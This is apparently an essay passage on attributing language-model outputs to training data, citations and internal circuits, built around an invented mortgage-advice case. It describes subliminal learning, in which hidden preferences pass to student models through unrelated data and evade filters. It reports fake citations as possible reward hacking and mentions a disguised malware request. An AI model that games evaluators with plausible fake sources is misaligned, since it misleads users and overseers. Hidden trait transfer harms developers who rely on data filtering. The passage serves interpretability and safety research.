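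In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard keyword search, on about 5,400 facts. On one measure, a method scored 1 for a fact if its top result stated the fact, ½ if the second result was the first to do so, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338.

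For the other measure, influence, the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11 per cent on average, compared with 0.83 per cent for those from keyword search. So the passages that best state a fact are often not the ones that most affect whether the model gets it right. The extra step directly tests a passage's effect on the model, though it is not the same as training the model without the passage from the beginning.

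Many influential passages seemed to work by association. When the model correctly named the city where Alemayehu Shumye had died, the most influential passage was about someone else called Alemayehu. Other results look like noise, such as an announcement for a comics podcast that ranked as the most influential passage for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit. The gap between the passages that stated a fact and those that influenced the answer narrowed in larger models with more training, but it did not disappear.

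The model's mistakes are closer to the mortgage case. Chang and colleagues found supporting passages for 28.5 per cent of the answers their test marked as wrong, often because the answer was also acceptable, as when the model called the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor. Far more of the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information. Rule 7.4 could have arisen in the same way, in which case the investigator would find some passages about lending codes and others about numbered rules, but none containing the error.

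### Near-exact influence, at a price

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate influence almost exactly by fixing every random choice in training, much as an exact replay does. They give each training example an adjustable weight, normally 1, and work backwards through all the updates to find how the output responds to each weight. For the one-parameter model with A first, let a be the weight of A and b the weight of B. The final value is then:

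w = 0.5a(1 − 2b)

When both weights are 1, a small increase in b lowers w at a rate of 1.0, and a small increase in a lowers it at a rate of 0.5. Removing B should therefore raise w by 1.0 and removing A should raise it by 0.5, and both predictions are exactly right. But MAGIC predicts the effect of removing several examples by adding their separate effects, which gives 1.5 for A and B together instead of the correct 0.5.

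Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model repeatedly, each time leaving out a random 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data. The correlation between MAGIC's predicted losses and the actual ones was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the team removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent.

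This is strong evidence that the influence of an example on one particular model is a definite, calculable quantity. However, the test on Gemma-2B covered only fine-tuning, and much of the information in a language model comes from pretraining. MAGIC also works only if small changes in the weights have proportionately small effects, and developers may have to adapt their training method to achieve this. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because tracing each output takes three to five times as much as training the model. At that rate, tracing a single answer from Open-1B to its pretraining data would occupy the 48 GPUs that trained it for roughly three to five months.

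*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to trace many outputs. The method combines several outputs in one backward pass and estimates the training data's influence on each output from a limited number of such passes. The largest language model tested had 92 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial assistants.

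### Influence on one model and on models like it

Fixing the random choices also narrows the question to a single training run. The investigator wants to know why this assistant cited rule 7.4, while a developer preparing the next version wants to know which data tend to produce invented rules. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that when training runs on the same data differ, no method can attribute the differences to the data, because they come from chance.

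*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the whole range of models that training could produce with and without an example. In the one-parameter model, suppose the two orders are equally likely. With both examples, the final w is either −0.5 or 0.5, and the average is 0. Without A, w is always 0. Removing A eliminates the variation but leaves the average unchanged, even though A changed w by 0.5 in each run.

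The researchers found the opposite pattern in a small regression task, where removing one example changed the average prediction modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. They tested their methods only on small networks. Still, the distinction would matter to the bank, because a passage could be essential to this assistant producing rule 7.4 without affecting how often such assistants invent rules on average.

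### How well current methods do

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways researchers test these methods. One is to retrain models on random subsets of the data and check the method's predictions against the results, as Ilyas and Engstrom did. The other is to check whether the method ranks passages known to support a fact above the rest. Chang and colleagues' results show that a method's success at finding supporting passages is weak evidence that it can find influential ones.

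Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to establish which sentences an attribution method should find. They trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on all the data, and the other on the same data without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, it presumably did so from those sentences, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. The three methods they tested mostly found relevant sentences, but these did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. How often they did varied with the method, the model size and what the model had learned.

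*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data. Methods also differ in what they measure. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), for example, describes training one copy of the model towards an output and another away from it, then ranking the training samples by how much their loss changes.

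*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. In a lawsuit over the mortgage advice, the model's developer and the owner of a lending forum could each commission an analysis, and each could get a ranking that listed someone else's text as the main influence. A court would need to know how well each method had predicted the results of retraining a comparable model.

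### Why a verbatim match is not an influence

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training data for matching text instead of estimating influence. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the system finds the longest stretches of an output that appear word for word in the training data. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Keyword ranking then puts the most relevant documents first.

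Anyone with the data can confirm such a match, which is an advantage over a disputed estimate. A long, distinctive match is good evidence that the model copied something. But a match shows only that two texts share wording. If thousands of documents contain the same phrase, removing any one of them would probably change nothing. In the one-parameter model with B first, a search would find B in the training data even though B had no effect.

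Influential text may also share no wording with the output, like the scene with Hal. The search can miss even copied text if someone changes a few words. When researchers renamed the variables in computer code, they broke the matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a competing method on snippets longer than 15. A search for "rule 7.4 of the national lending code" would probably find nothing, and a search for "rule 7.4" alone might match many unrelated rulebooks.

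### Subliminal learning

Training data can influence a model even when a reader would find nothing relevant in it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may say "cat" much more often than before.

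The instruction appears to slightly change which numbers the teacher prefers. Because the student starts with the same parameters, training it to prefer those numbers can also make it prefer cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes Blank and colleagues' finding that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity. The student learns to add a similar vector.

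Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but only to 12.9 per cent when the researchers left out the system prompt they had used in fine-tuning. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. It was weak when the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained every parameter. Their Llama 3.1 model showed no effect.

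But other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond lists of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) reports that a preference for dolphins passed to a student model through accurate paraphrases of ordinary text. The preference rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. That study used the same model as teacher and student. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which biases passed between different model families, such as Gemma and GPT. Filters could not reliably remove the bias, even when the researchers told the filtering models what to look for.

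These findings create a problem for documentation that describes training data by content, which might list subjects, languages, sources and what the developers filtered out. For the student model that developed a preference for cats, such documentation could accurately report 10,000 lists of numbers without any hint of cats. Filtering by content fails for the same reason. This is a practical concern because, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models.

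A record of where the data came from would help more. It could identify the teacher and include its instruction to love cats. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests tracking the origin of data and testing the model that generated them. These measures would not catch everything, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may acquire traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own. Analysis can also reveal more than reading does. Researchers studying phantom transfer could identify the topic of a hidden bias from simple numerical summaries of the text, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified a student's acquired traits from the changes in its parameters, without using the training data. The failure of content descriptions is therefore mostly contingent, since other records and tools can make up for it.

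Identifying the training data that caused a behaviour may still not explain it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that even someone who correctly traced a behaviour to seemingly unrelated data would not know how the two were connected. For example, an investigator could prove by retraining that a file of numbers had made a model's outputs favour cats, and still find nothing in the numbers related to cats.

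### Limits of cost and limits of principle

Most obstacles to data attribution come from limited computing resources or limited access to training data. Chang and colleagues' search index for one fairly small model took up 87 terabytes. Developers of the leading commercial models keep their training data secret, so the bank's investigator probably could not begin. With a complete record and unlimited computing power, she could remove any set of passages, retrain the model with everything else unchanged and see whether it still cited rule 7.4. The limits on answering such questions are therefore contingent by the complete-record test.

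But the answers may not identify anything worth calling a source. If 100,000 passages each made rule 7.4 slightly more probable, a complete list of them would be accurate but of little use to her, since removing any one would leave the advice unchanged. If the model had instead recited a paragraph that appeared in only one document, that document would be an obvious source. But when influence is widely spread, the lack of a single source results from how the model learned, so better records cannot change it.

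Records also cannot settle how to divide credit among examples whose effects interact. Some attribution methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an example's effect over every possible order of adding the examples to the training set. For the model trained on A and then B, adding A to an empty training set raises the final w by 0.5, while adding it to a set that already contains B lowers w by 0.5. A therefore gets a Shapley value of 0, and B gets −0.5, the entire result. Yet removing A alone would change the result by 0.5. Both methods describe the same training runs correctly, and the choice between them depends on what people want "credit" to mean.

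Sometimes the training data contains no examples of the pattern an investigator wants to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data. The model still learned to handle such phrases, apparently from related ones, so an investigator tracing this ability would find only sentences without the pattern. This limitation and the spread of influence would remain even with a complete record of every document and update, so both are structural for the outputs they affect.

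If the investigator found a dominant source for rule 7.4, such as a forum where people posted made-up lending rules, the posters would owe the customer no explanation, since they never advised him. The developer could still be asked why it trained the model on that forum, and could leave the forum out next time. If the influence came from 100,000 scattered passages, the developer could explain its general rules for choosing data, but it would have no decision about any single passage to defend.

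## Whether compression destroys the link to sources

Kelly argues in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* that a language model cannot learn where each fact came from and name the source along with the fact, because of what training keeps and loses. This argument does not depend on his point about missing design decisions. If he is right, the investigator of the mortgage complaint cannot use the model to trace an answer to its evidence, however accurate the answer is.

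### Kelly's compression argument

Kelly describes training as a form of compression that keeps whatever recurs in the training text. An academic citation, for example, usually follows a claim and gives a surname and a year. Kelly calls such recurring patterns statistical structure. He contrasts them with indexical structure, the recoverable relation between a statement and the particular experiment, document or observation behind it. He thinks compression cannot preserve this relation because it belongs to a single occasion. A model that writes "Smith (2019)" has learned what citations look like and where they go, but has kept no link to what Smith wrote. On this account, the mortgage assistant produced "rule 7.4" because financial advice is often followed by a numbered rule.

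Kelly also distinguishes accuracy from grounding. An output is accurate if it is correct, and grounded if the process that produced it followed the evidence for it. A court transcript deserves trust because it rests on sworn testimony and cross-examination, not only because transcripts tend to be right. A model may correctly state that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but it does so because many texts contain that statement, without drawing on any measurement.

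Kelly derives from this a limit he calls the Grounding Ceiling. A larger model will make fewer mistakes and be better calibrated, but it still works by reconstructing patterns, so greater capability cannot by itself ground its outputs. Greater capability may even make the problem harder to notice, since a larger model's citations look more convincing.

Kelly cites a result by Delétang and colleagues, that predicting text and compressing it are formally equivalent, to show that training is compression. A program can encode a text with a model's probabilities, using about −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gave probability p. In the textbook example with "So long and thanks for", the word "all" would take about 1.2 bits and the less probable "that" about 3.6. A model that predicts better therefore produces a smaller file.

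But this kind of compression is lossless. Anyone with both the model and the encoded file can recover every word, including a passage that occurred only once. A chatbot has only the model, so the amount of rare detail in its parameters has to be measured rather than inferred from the equivalence.

### What models retain from rare passages

Kelly writes that "what does not recur is not encoded as such". Researchers can test a version of this by giving a model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it continues word for word. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) counts a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32. Some memorised passages had appeared at most five times in the training data, while some passages that had appeared more often were not memorised, so repetition alone does not determine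 whether a passage is memorised.

Some of the text that models copy seems to occur only once in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 unprompted outputs in which the model Comma copied at least 50 tokens in a row from its training data. The first 50 tokens of the longest copied stretch occurred exactly once in the data for 18 per cent of these outputs, and at least 100 times for 40 per cent. The share of outputs whose copied text was used only once in training may be lower than 18 per cent, because an exact search misses near-copies and developers sometimes train on the same data more than once.

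Most of the evidence still supports Kelly's premise as a tendency. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes repetition as one of the clearest predictors of memorisation, and *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, argues that extracting exact text usually requires a fair amount of repetition. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers inserted sentences into the training data a controlled number of times, then tested whether models preferred them to paraphrases. Models began to do so at about four copies. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared models trained further on certain code with models that were not, and attributed near-verbatim memorisation to that training for only 0.3 to 1.0 per cent of samples.

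A model can also recite a memorised paragraph without any indication of where it came from, so a memorised passage is not a link to a source. The more serious difficulty for Kelly is that links to sources often do recur. An experiment happens once, but thousands of later papers may cite it for the same finding. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 generate 100 computer-science references and compared their accuracy with the works' citation counts, a rough measure of repetition in the training data. He concluded that memorisation comes in degrees and follows the uneven distribution of knowledge in that data.

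Kelly anticipates part of this. He accepts that a model can learn the contexts in which people cite Smith, but denies that this amounts to a pointer to Smith's work. His argument then no longer depends on what recurs in the training data, because even a perfectly learned association would not count as a pointer.

### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

Researchers have tried to train models to link what they learn to its sources. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from fragments of the surnames in it. They then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on these documents, with the identifier after every sentence. Finally, they used half of the documents to teach the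 model to answer questions and cite identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

When the model answered a test question correctly, its first choice of identifier was also correct 47.3 per cent of the time. With random eight-digit identifiers, which contain no clue to the contents, the figure was 39.8 per cent. The program allowed the model to produce only existing identifiers, but there were 100,000 of them, so random guessing would almost never have succeeded.

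*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers instead of invented biographies, with document titles as identifiers. It also included fictional documents written after the model's original training. Adding the title to each document ("passive indexing") worked poorly. "Active indexing" also added generated questions and answers that restated the facts in many ways. Some named a document and asked about its contents, while others gave facts and asked for the titles of the documents that supported them. The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that supported the claim or matched the expected document, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and for GPT-4.1, which received a few examples but no extra training.

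| Source documents | Qwen, passive indexing | Qwen, active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

The comparison with GPT-4.1 is somewhat unfair. The researchers restricted Qwen to titles in the collection but could not do the same for GPT-4.1. Another model had also made up titles for some of the web pages. Still, GPT-4.1 answered the questions about scientific papers far better than Qwen but could not cite the papers, so knowing a fact and knowing its source are different abilities.

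Active indexing taught Qwen more than how to guess plausible titles. In a separate test on the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by how closely they resembled each answer, and the correct title came 208th on average. About 40 per cent of the citations were still right where the titles helped least, compared with 56 per cent where the titles helped most.

These experiments support Kelly's premise about recurrence but undermine his conclusion. Khalifa and colleagues' model learned to cite only when it saw several copies of each document with the sentences shuffled. Copying the facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Huang and colleagues found that showing Qwen the same text more times could make it much better at naming a document from the full text but slightly worse at naming the source of its own answers. Varied practice in connecting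 facts with titles did help. Links to particular documents rarely recur in the right form by themselves, but developers can make them recur, and the model will then learn some of them through gradient descent.

Larger models learned more of these links, but only when the researchers trained them to do so, which fits Kelly's claim that scale alone is not enough. The method also requires much more training text. Huang and colleagues added 2.75 billion tokens of practice material to a collection of 390 million. At that ratio, the 5.9 trillion tokens behind Olmo 3 would need about 42 trillion more. Roughly seven in ten citations were still wrong, so nobody could yet rely on them without checking.

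### A pointer or a correct guess

Whether a learned title counts as a pointer depends on whether Kelly requires it to identify a document that supports the output or the document the model learned from. In proposing how to evaluate models, he asks how far "an independent verifier" could recover the relation between an output and its evidence. A correct title meets this standard, because anyone with the collection can open the document and check the output against it. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, each fact came from a single document, so a correct identifier also named the document from which the model had learned the fact. In real text, many documents may state the same fact, and only an estimate of influence could show whether the cited one had contributed to the output.

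Elsewhere Kelly sets a stricter standard, arguing that a scholar's citation is a pointer because the scholar read the source, judged what it supported and cited it for that reason. A model that has learned to associate facts with titles has done none of this, so in his view its citations would be guesses even if they were always correct. This standard seems too strict, because it would also exclude a reference that a scholar copied from someone else's footnote without reading the work, even though readers could look it up as easily as any other.

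The stricter standard also makes the claim very hard to refute. Kelly bases the claim on how models are trained and explicitly not on their observed behavior. If a model that always named the right source would still fail the standard, no measurement of citations could count against the claim, and the bank could not use it to judge whether customers can check what its assistant cites. Under the verifier's standard, the claim can be tested, and the experiments contradict its strongest form. Kelly's companion paper, *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, adopts the compression account as a working premise and does not defend it further.

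Kelly is still right that a model trained in the ordinary way will not learn most of the links between facts and sources, and that no documentation written afterwards can put them into the parameters. An investigator with the training data could search it for a document that supports an answer, but she would be finding the evidence herself. The limitation comes from the usual training method, and developers could partly remove it by training differently.

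### Invented references

Models without a search tool still invent many references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from medical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply the missing reference. They looked up every title in four bibliographic databases. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent gave a title that matched no paper. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 per cent.

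The errors look much as Kelly would predict. When a response identified a real paper, the journal was right 97 per cent of the time, but the author list only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the co-authors were invented. A model had kept the name that recurs in later citations and filled in the rest with plausible ones.

But in the best result, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a real paper with every detail correct in 54.6 per cent of its responses, without looking anything up. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models cannot point to particular sources. The figure reflects whether a reader could find the source, but not whether it was a good one to cite, because Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the papers supported the passages.

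Kelly's argument also explains only why a model may lack the right reference, not why it gives a false one instead of giving none. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1 per cent of responses and invented one in 10.2 per cent, the lowest rate of any model tested, but 21.3 per cent of the references it did give were invented. Most other models hardly ever declined.

Post-training may be part of the reason models invent citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that preference training rewards answers that look well supported, and that evaluators who don't check a citation will like a fake one as much as a real one. It proposes comparing the same model before and after each stage of post-training to see whether it invents more citations. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that open models from 2026 cited far more than their 2025 predecessors when both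 lacked internet access, so users saw more invented references per answer. It tentatively suggests that developers had trained the newer models to use search tools, and that the models kept producing citations without them. If either explanation is right, developers could reduce the problem by rewarding models for leaving a citation out.

### Retrieval and the whole system

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model cites them in its answer. If the mortgage assistant had worked this way, the search would have returned the relevant parts of the lending code, and the bank could have logged which ones.

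Kelly replies that retrieval works around the Grounding Ceiling without removing it. Any recoverable link to a source comes from the search program, a different kind of process, because compression cannot provide one. The model that writes the answer is unchanged.

This describes the parts fairly, but the customer is concerned with the whole product, as with a program that blocks any rule missing from the lending code. By separating the two components, Kelly keeps his claim about the model but gives up any general claim that a product built on a model cannot link its answers to evidence. The reply is most useful as a warning that adding documents to a model's input does not ensure that the model will use them.

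A citation can fail in several ways, and some are much easier to detect than others.

| Failure | Example from the bank | How the investigator could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Rule 7.4 | Look for it in the lending code |
| The source does not support the claim | A real rule that covers only business loans | Read the rule |
| The source supports the claim, but the model did not use it | A rule that the search found, cited for an answer the model produced from memory | Change the wording of the rule and ask again |

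When a chatbot searches the web, most of the web addresses it cites come from the search results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that in real conversations, about 95 per cent of the 168,510 addresses ChatGPT cited came from its search results, as did all 7,610 cited by the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Some addresses from outside the results are false, though not all. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that commercial models and research agents (which run many searches and write up the results) fabricated between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses they gave.

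A citation may link to a real page that does not support the claim. The same paper cites an earlier evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that as research agents searched more deeply, their cited claims became less accurate, while superficial measures of citation quality stayed about the same, so a customer who only clicked on the links might not notice the decline.

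Legal questions are closest to the mortgage case. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 33 models 500 questions from Thai court decisions and graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the standards of the Thai bar examination. With a search tool available, 27 models scored higher and six scored lower, though four of those six never used it. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 3.79 to 6.39. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 7.40 without the search tool, 7.78 with it, and 8.04 when the researchers supplied the sections of law that the court had relied on. For the strongest models, retrieval improves answers only modestly, and its main value to an investigator is that it lets her see which texts the model received.

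She would also need to know the date of those texts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that half of 156,650 Thai decisions cited law that had since changed. A reader who looks up a cited section could therefore find different words from those the court applied. If the bank's lending code had been revised since the customer took his loan, the investigator would need the version in force on the day of the advice. The bank can easily solve this problem if it keeps old versions and logs which one the assistant searched.

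Finding out whether a model used the source it cited is harder. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by changing facts in the retrieved documents. If the documents stated that a bridge opened in 1937, the researchers could change the year to 1962 everywhere and ask again. A model that still answered 1937 had relied on memory rather than the documents. Across six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

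One Qwen model relied on memory for 4.6 per cent of claims when the false date was only a few years from the true one, and for 16.3 per cent when it was more than a century away. Ignoring an absurd date may be sensible, so the higher figures probably overstate how often models disregard ordinary documents. The models tested were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more often than smaller ones, so greater size may not solve the problem.

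Abbas and colleagues also tried programs that judge whether a document supports a claim, and found them no better than chance at identifying answers that the model had given from memory. In this experiment the edited documents contradicted those answers, so a better checker should have caught many of them. In ordinary use, a model may give the right answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees with it. Even a perfect checker would pass that citation, because the document supports the answer even though the answer did not come from it.

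Such a citation would often be enough for the customer, who wants to check the advice, but it could mislead the investigator, who wants to explain why the model gave it. The log would correctly show that the search found the rule and that the answer cited it, even though the answer did not depend on it. She could find this out by replaying the conversation with an altered rule. The bank could also have a program copy the text of each cited rule from the code into the answer. The source of the quotation would then be certain, but the model would still choose which rule to quote.

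## Tracing an output through the model's internal mechanisms

Replaying the conversation with an altered rule can show whether the mortgage assistant's answer depended on that rule, but not how the model used the text to produce the answer. To explain how the model used rule 7.4, someone would have to describe the numbers it computed in terms a person can follow, then show by experiment that the description is right.

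### Features, superposition and circuits

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal activity, which it updates layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the information at each token using units called neurons. Researchers first tried to understand models by studying what each neuron responds to, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

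For example, a model with two neurons could represent three concepts, each with its own pattern of activity. Multiplying each neuron's value by the corresponding value in a concept's pattern, then adding the two results, gives the reading for that concept.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for "loan" | Reading for "law" | Reading for "number" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
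| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Number | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Loan and law | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for "law" and "number", so that value alone can't distinguish them. The readings can, because they are positive only for concepts that are present. When all three concepts are present, they cancel out, so superposition works only if few concepts are active at once.

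Researchers call such patterns features. In a real model they don't know the features in advance, so they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. The autoencoder learns many features and rebuilds each list of activity from just a few of them. Kelly mentions a model with 512 neurons in which this method found more than 4,000 interpretable features. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Features that work together form a circuit.

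### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic traces a single token of output by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on one another.

| Step | What the researchers do | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Train a "cross-layer transcoder", a network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features instead of neurons | The imitation is imperfect |
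| Correction | For the chosen prompt, add whatever the imitation missed as "error nodes", and copy the attention pattern from the original model | Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph cannot explain why attention moved information |
| Links | Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output | Inactive features do not appear |
| Pruning | Remove nodes and links with little influence, then group related features by hand | About a fifth of the explained behaviour, for a tenfold cut in the number of nodes |
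| Intervention | Suppress or activate features in the original model and compare the result with the graph | Most tests cover whole groups of features |

The strength of a link from a source feature s to a target t is:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

a(s) is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1.2. If a "state" feature contributes another 0.3 and an error node 0.5, the total input to "Texas" is 2, and the quarter that comes from the error node is unexplained. The contributions add up this way only because the researchers hold the attention pattern fixed.

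After the correction step, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. This is weak evidence that the graph is right, because the error nodes are defined to make up any difference. Ameisen and colleagues stress that the replacement model may produce the same output by a different mechanism, so most of the evidence for the graph has to come from the interventions.

### A two-step answer and an invented one

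In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the same team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly added "Austin". The model may have memorised a similar sentence, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

The graph indicated that the model had done both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Dallas also had a direct link to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

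The researchers then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the model's features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a mistaken account would be unlikely to predict that answer. Nobody designed the step, but researchers could find it and use it to change the output.

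Some checks give less clear results. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features works out the last digit while another estimates the size of the total. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the estimate but worked out the last digit by adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but it gave 91.

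A third case is closer to rule 7.4. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that represent being unable to answer. These are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. In one example, the model invented a paper by a real researcher, apparently because the name was familiar enough to suppress the default features even though the model could not name any of the researcher's papers.

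The mortgage assistant may have failed in the same way, with the words "national lending code" suppressing the "can't answer" features even though the model had retained none of the code's rules. The investigator could test this by reactivating those features and checking whether the assistant declines to cite a rule. If it did, she would have a partial explanation, which the log could not provide, of why the model made up a rule instead of declining to cite one.

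### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist, but are poor evidence of how often an investigator would find one.

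The replacement also only approximates the original model. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best transcoder produced the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. This was a hard test because the researchers had left out prompts where the model was wrong or very confident. For Haiku, even a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent.

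Some failures come from the decision to hold attention fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why the model attended to it. The model did so because the word followed "Aunt", and induction heads continue such patterns. The method therefore leaves out the central part of one of the best-understood circuits in language models. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph left out the computation that selected the right year.

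In other cases, error nodes hide nearly all of the mechanism. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and misspellings, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that had caused it.

Labels can also be wrong. Even in arithmetic, where they could check every case, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding 6 and 9. A lawyer reading a graph of the mortgage advice would depend on labels for much vaguer concepts, with no complete list of cases to check them against.

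Most of these limitations look contingent. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ways to extend the graphs to attention, and larger transcoders left less unexplained. An experienced researcher usually needs only one or two hours to get the overall picture from a successful graph, though the checks take longer. Each graph covers only one token, but the investigator would need to explain just the few that made up the rule number. Outsiders can use the method on open models with a public program, *circuit-tracer*, if someone has already trained suitable transcoders. They could not use it on a commercial model whose developer keeps the parameters secret.

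### Reading concepts the model does not write

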